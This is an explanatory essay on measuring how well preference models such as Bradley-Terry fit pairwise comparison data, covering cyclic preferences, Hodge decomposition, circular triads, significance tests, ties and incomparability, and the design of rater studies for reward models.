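Suppose two diners compare the four meals of steak or fish with red or white wine, and each judges all six pairs equally often. The first follows the Bradley-Terry model with scores of 3 for steak with red, 2 for fish with white, 1 for steak with white and 0 for fish with red. The second rejects fish with red 95% of the time. Among the other meals, she chooses steak with red over fish with white, fish with white over steak with white, and steak with white over steak with red, each 90% of the time. With unlimited data, the best log losses are:

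| Diner | Dish score plus wine score | One score per meal | One probability per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orderly but not additive | 0.653 | 0.445 | 0.445 |
| Circular | 0.545 | 0.446 | 0.262 |

The second diner produces both gaps because her choice between steak and fish also depends on the wine.

A gap between the second and third models can appear without a cycle, as it does for the rater who follows her ranking 90% of the time, whose gap is 0.024. To handle her case, we can add a model that keeps one score per option but lets the probability follow any curve that never falls as the score difference grows. A flat stretch in the curve can give 90% for both small and large differences, so this model fits her choices exactly, but no such curve can fit a cycle. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) compares the ordinary model with an isotonic, or order-preserving,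 variant, using the error in the predicted win probabilities and Kendall's tau, which measures how closely two rankings agree.

More flexible models also fit more noise. With 30 options, the second model has 29 free score differences and the third has 435 probabilities. In large samples, each unnecessary parameter lowers the total training loss by about half a unit on average. If a rater judges three pairs ten times each, the third model's loss is therefore about 0.017 lower per comparison even when the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right. That difference is as large as most of the real gap in the 90% example. The Akaike information criterion corrects for this by adding one unit to the total loss for every parameter.

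Held-out data provide a more direct check. Lee and Chen used 20% of their match records to decide how flexible their pairwise model should be. On the test records, the pairwise model's log loss was 11% lower than the Bradley-Terry model's for *StarCraft II* but 3% higher for tennis.

*The analysis of paired comparison data in the presence of cyclicality* (Singh and Davidov, 2024) shows that unnecessary flexibility makes estimates less precise. It studies comparisons that record the size of a difference, such as a winning margin. If a model with one score per option is correct and all pairs are compared equally often, the scores estimate the difference between two options about K/2 times as precisely as that pair's own comparisons do, where K is the number of options. With 30 options, the scores are about 15 times as precise because they also use each option's comparisons with the other 28.

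The choice of held-out data also affects what the test measures. Holding back some judgements of each pair tests the fitted probabilities, while holding back whole pairs tests whether the model can predict comparisons it has never seen. A model that only fits a separate probability to each pair can't make such predictions. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of language models' film choices, holds back whole pairs by dividing them into five parts and predicting each part from the other four.

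If each answer appears in only one comparison, the second and third models always have the same loss, so comparing them can't reveal a cycle.

### Features and disagreement

Dong and colleagues divide the misfit in another way. They start from the excess loss, which is the model's log loss minus the lowest loss possible for a model that knows the pooled preference on every pair. They prove that

excess loss = embedding loss + agreement cost.

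The embedding is the set of features the model uses to calculate the reward. The embedding loss is the error from replacing each pair's preference with the average over all pairs that have the same features. The agreement cost is the additional error from replacing those averages with predictions from a single score.

Both costs are averages of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the extra log loss from predicting a probability q when the true one is p:

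p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

In their example of a two-thirds cycle, a model that uses only the first of two features can't distinguish A from C. Two thirds of raters prefer A to B and one third prefer C to B, so the average is one half. Counting only pairs of different answers, the embedding loss is 0.057 and the agreement cost is zero, since equal scores match the averages. With both features, the embedding loss is zero and the agreement cost is 0.057, so the total is unchanged.

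Adding features can't increase the embedding loss. Dong and colleagues also give a lower bound on the agreement cost, and adding features can't decrease this bound. For any one set of features, the agreement cost has a second lower bound, based on how far the log-odds around each triangle are from adding up to zero. In the example, this second bound is about a third of the actual cost.

They tested the theory on one synthetic dataset and three real ones. For the synthetic dataset, they simulated several types of rater whose scores combined a ranking, a cyclic component that differed between types, and noise. The real datasets were Jester (people's ratings of jokes), Sushi (people's rankings of kinds of sushi), and MT-Bench (human judgements of conversations with chatbots). For these three, they took features from pretrained models that turn text into lists of numbers.

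As they increased the number of features, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number of features. They also alternated between fitting rewards and making high-reward answers more common in the synthetic data. Over ten rounds, the total excess loss and the embedding loss grew, while the agreement cost rose or fell depending on the number of features.

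Dong and colleagues conclude that the largest set of features may not be the best. But adding features to a set can't raise the lowest achievable total loss, because the model can ignore them. Overfitting doesn't explain the rise in loss on the real data, since they calculated the losses on the full datasets. The rise probably comes from how they fitted the scores. For example, gradient descent may have stopped before reaching the minimum.

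Their proof also assumes that no prediction is more extreme than the averaged preference for that pair. They call this condition mild, but the best-fitting scores can violate it, as they did when the Bradley-Terry model predicted 96% for a choice the rater makes 90% of the time.

Cycles are not the only possible source of agreement cost. The dish and wine features distinguish all four meals, so the embedding loss is zero for the orderly diner. If the reward has to be a sum, her whole excess loss of about 0.21 counts as agreement cost, even though her preferences contain no cycle. Comparing the additive model with one that gives each meal its own free score separates the misfit caused by the additive form from the misfit caused by cycles. Any cycles in Jester and Sushi come from disagreement between people, as in Makhijani and Ugander's joke ratings.

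### Separating the scores from the cycle

A Hodge decomposition divides the log-odds into a part that scores can explain and a part made up of preference cycles, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) introduced this method to the study of rankings.

Suppose the log-odds are 1.0 for A over B, 0.8 for B over C and 0.3 for C over A, so people make these choices 73%, 69% and 57% of the time. If scores explained the log-odds exactly, the log-odds would add up to zero, but they add up to 2.1. When all pairs have equal weight, the decomposition assigns a third of this, 0.7, to each pair as the cyclic part, and the remainder is the score difference.

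| Choice | Log-odds | Cyclic part | Score difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| B over C | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| C over A | 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.4 |

Scores of 0.4 for A, 0.1 for B and 0 for C give these differences, and no other scores give a smaller sum of squared errors.

The squares of the two parts add up to the squares of the log-odds:

1.0² + 0.8² + 0.3² = 1.73

0.3² + 0.1² + 0.4² = 0.26

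3 × 0.7² = 1.47

The cyclic share is therefore 1.47/1.73, or 85%. With more options, if people have compared every pair, each option's score is its average log-odds against all the options, counting zero against itself. The cyclic part is what remains after subtracting the score differences from the log-odds.

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) shows that when the log-odds are small, the Bradley-Terry model's excess log loss is about one eighth of the average squared cyclic part. In the example, this gives 0.49/8 = 0.061, close to the actual excess of 0.057.

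The "cyclic part" can be large even when no preferences form a cycle, so the name is slightly misleading. Suppose people choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% and B over C 88%. These majorities match the ranking A, B, C, but the cyclic share is 31% and the fitted scores put B above A. Xing uses an example like this to argue that attention may be the cause. If the difference between B and C is easy to notice but A's advantages are subtle, raters choose B over C more reliably than A over C, even though A is better than B.

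Missing comparisons also affect the results. In an example from Singh and Davidov, comparing all the pairs among four options gives scores of 0, 1, 0 and −1. If people with the same preferences compare only the first option with the second, the second with the third, and the third with the fourth, the scores are −1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The fourth option moves from last place to joint first. The second set of scores fits the three comparisons exactly, because they don't form a loop.

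If the comparisons form a loop of four options but nobody has compared the options diagonally across it, we can detect an inconsistency around the loop but can't trace it to a triangle of three options. This kind of inconsistency is called the harmonic part. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) notes that it disappears when the model covers every pair.

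### The cyclic part of chatbot votes

Xing applied the decomposition to 57,477 votes between 64 language models on Chatbot Arena. After dropping ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 non-tied votes, Xing kept the largest connected group, which had 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes.

The cyclic share was 4.2%. Random variation makes this share greater than zero even if the Bradley-Terry model is correct, so Xing simulated the votes 2,000 times from the fitted model. The average cyclic share in the simulations was 2.5%, and fewer than 1% of them reached 4.2%. This is good evidence that no set of scores generated the votes.

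But the scores still fit well. Their loss was about 0.0024 nats per vote higher than that of the observed frequencies, or only about 0.0009 higher after a rough correction for noise. For the two-thirds cycle, the difference is about 0.057. No individual triangle stood out, and the excess was no longer clearly significant when Xing counted ties as half a win for each model. The votes came from many people and prompts, so they don't show that any one person's preferences are intransitive.

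### Counting cycles and reversals

Other measures use only the direction of each preference. In 1940, Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith proposed counting circular triads, which are groups of three options that form a cycle. We can calculate this count from each option's number of wins. In a triad without a cycle, exactly one option beats the other two. An option with *a* wins does this in *a*(*a* − 1)/2 triads, so adding these up for all options and subtracting the sum from the total number of triads gives the number of circular ones.

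For example, suppose a person ranks five items from A to E but prefers D to B. The items have 4, 2, 2, 2 and 0 wins. Five items form ten triads. The win counts give 6 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 9 transitive triads, so the remaining one is circular.

We can also measure misfit by the smallest number of preferences we must reverse for a ranking to fit them all. Removing preferences instead gives the same number. The linear program from the difference-vector test measures the total shortfall. If each option has its own feature, only cycles can cause a shortfall.

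The table compares these measures with the cyclic share. The first three use the majority preference on each pair.

| Preferences | Circular triads | Fewest reversals | Shortfall | Cyclic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three options in the Hodge example | 1 | 1 | 3 | 85% |
| Three ranked options, 90% on every pair | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11% |
| Ten ranked options, 90% on every pair | 0 | 0 | 0 | 27% |
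| The same ten, but the last beats the first 90% of the time | 8 | 1 | 10 | 41% |

In the last row, a single reversed preference produces eight circular triads, one with each of the options ranked between the first and last. The number of reversals is the best guide to how many judgements might be mistaken, but the hardest to calculate for large sets. The shortfall is easy to calculate but grows with the length of the cycle. Only the cyclic share reflects how strong the preferences are, and it must be compared with simulated data because some rankings give a nonzero share.

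Counts of circular triads need a similar baseline. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* compares the observed share of circular triads with the shares in two simulations that use the same pairs and the same number of comparisons per pair. One simulation makes each choice by coin toss, and the other draws choices from the fitted Bradley-Terry scores. An observed share below the coin-toss share shows only that the choices aren't random, while a share above the Bradley-Terry one is evidence that the fitted scores don't fully account for the choices.

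### Formal tests

The usual test of the Bradley-Terry model is a likelihood-ratio test. Its statistic is twice the reduction in total log loss from giving each pair its own probability. If the Bradley-Terry model is correct and each pair has many comparisons, the statistic follows a chi-square distribution. When the comparisons connect all the options, the degrees of freedom are the number of compared pairs minus the number of options, plus one.

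Even a cyclic share of 85%, as in the Hodge example, can go undetected in a small sample. The example has three options, which gives one degree of freedom, and its excess loss is 0.057 per comparison. If the observed frequencies match the probabilities exactly, ten judgements of each pair give a statistic of about 3.4 and a p-value of 0.07. Twenty judgements of each pair give a statistic of 6.8 and a p-value of 0.009.

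Preferences can be transitive even when a test rejects the Bradley-Terry model, so detecting intransitive preferences requires testing transitivity directly, as Regenwetter and colleagues and Birnbaum did with choices between gambles.

Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, compare tests for lack of fit when differences are measured on a continuous scale. Their test adds up the squared errors of the fitted scores over all pairs. In a simulation with 30 options, ten comparisons per pair and two cycles, it detected the misfit 82% of the time. A test that adds up the triads with significant inconsistencies detected it 50% of the time. Kendall and Babington Smith's count of circular triads, which ignores the size of each difference, detected it only 8% of the time.

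Some misfits are provably undetectable. The test can detect misfit only if people have compared all three pairs in at least one inconsistent triangle. If the number of cycles grows more slowly than the number of options, a test of the whole dataset eventually can't distinguish the cycles from noise, but researchers can still test a smaller group of options that they already suspect of forming cycles. If each pair has only one comparison, researchers can't separate cycles from random error unless they assume that some of the options are free of cycles.

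### Scoring "equally good" and "cannot compare"

Accuracy is a poor measure for rare labels. In Nielsen and Rigotti's main sample, people said they couldn't rank the gambles in about 3% of comparisons, so a model that never predicted this response would be about 97% accurate. It is more useful to report how many of the incomparable pairs the model identifies and how many of its "incomparable" predictions are correct.

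Log loss works for four labels as well as for two. Suppose raters prefer the first option in 40% of comparisons and the second in 40%, call the options equally good in 5% and call them incomparable in 15%. A model that always predicts these shares has a log loss of 1.17, which a useful model has to beat. Of this loss, 0.61 comes from predicting whether the rater will rank the pair, call it equal or call it incomparable, and 0.55 comes from predicting which option she prefers if she ranks it. A scalar reward model that cannot predict ties or incomparability can reduce only the second part.

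Log loss can also show which model of ties fits best. In Rao and Kupper's and Davidson's models, the chance of a tie depends only on the score gap. *EmoPrefer* (2025) instead uses a version of the Bradley-Terry model in which options with strengths θᵢ and θⱼ tie with probability

β / (θᵢ + θⱼ + β).

If β is 1, two options with strengths of 1 tie 33% of the time, but two with strengths of 10 tie only 5% of the time. The model therefore predicts fewer ties between two strong options than between two weak ones, even when the options in each pair are equally strong.

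We can check how often a scalar model gives one option a high chance of winning, such as 90%, on pairs that raters called incomparable.

We can also measure misfit by counting patterns that a model can't represent, as we do with circular triads. For a single score, these are the two patterns that no threshold can fit. For several additive scores, they are the incomparable pairs whose difference vectors lie in the cone built from the rater's strict preferences. A careless label can produce any of these patterns, so the same rater should judge the pairs again before we treat a pattern as real.

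### Collecting data that can show misfit

*Measuring Human-AI and AI-AI Teams in Multi-turn Layout Creation* (2026) uses a simple design that compares every pair of attempts at the same layout. Each of its five reference layouts has five attempts to recreate it, which gives ten pairs and ten complete triangles, or sets of three attempts in which every pair is compared. An eleventh pair, a strong attempt against an empty one, identifies raters who click at random. However, raters must choose one attempt in each pair, so they cannot report a tie.

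The same design could test how people judge chatbot answers if each rater judged all ten pairs twice, with separate responses for "equally good" and "cannot compare". A rater who can't compare the answers could also say whether she lacks information or finds that their advantages conflict. Swapping the answers' positions the second time would reveal any bias towards one side. Repeating some pairs in a later session would show whether preferences have changed.

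Researchers should design some sets of answers to test for a particular failure. Four answers that combine two levels of detail with two tones test additivity, because adding the detail produces the same difference vector in either tone. Two very different answers and a slightly improved version of each can reveal incomparability. They also need randomly chosen sets to estimate how common each failure is.

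Each record should identify the rater, the prompt and the session, and the dataset should list unjudged pairs separately from pairs a rater couldn't compare. Rater identities matter because people differ in how reliably they notice the same difference. Xing analysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. A given difference changed the log-odds six times as much for the most sensitive person as for the least sensitive.

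In the same experiment, people took an average of 2.2 seconds to choose when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest, whereas a single choice revealed almost nothing about the size of the difference. Response times might therefore also help to separate close pairs from pairs whose differences raters overlook, although judging angles is much simpler than judging answers.

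Researchers can fit the nested models to the first round of judgements and test them on the second. For an individual rater, the simplest pairwise model predicts that she will repeat her first-round judgements. If this model predicts the second round better than the best ranking of the five answers does, and the same cycles appear in both rounds, her preferences are probably intransitive.

Having fifty raters each judge all ten pairs of five answers twice takes 1,000 judgements, so this design suits a small diagnostic sample better than a whole training set. Concentrating judgements on a few pairs makes misfit easier to find. In one of Singh and Davidov's simulations, where most pairs had only a few comparisons, a test of all the pairs detected a cycle 11% of the time. Restricting the test to pairs with at least ten comparisons, which included those in the cycle, raised this to 68%.
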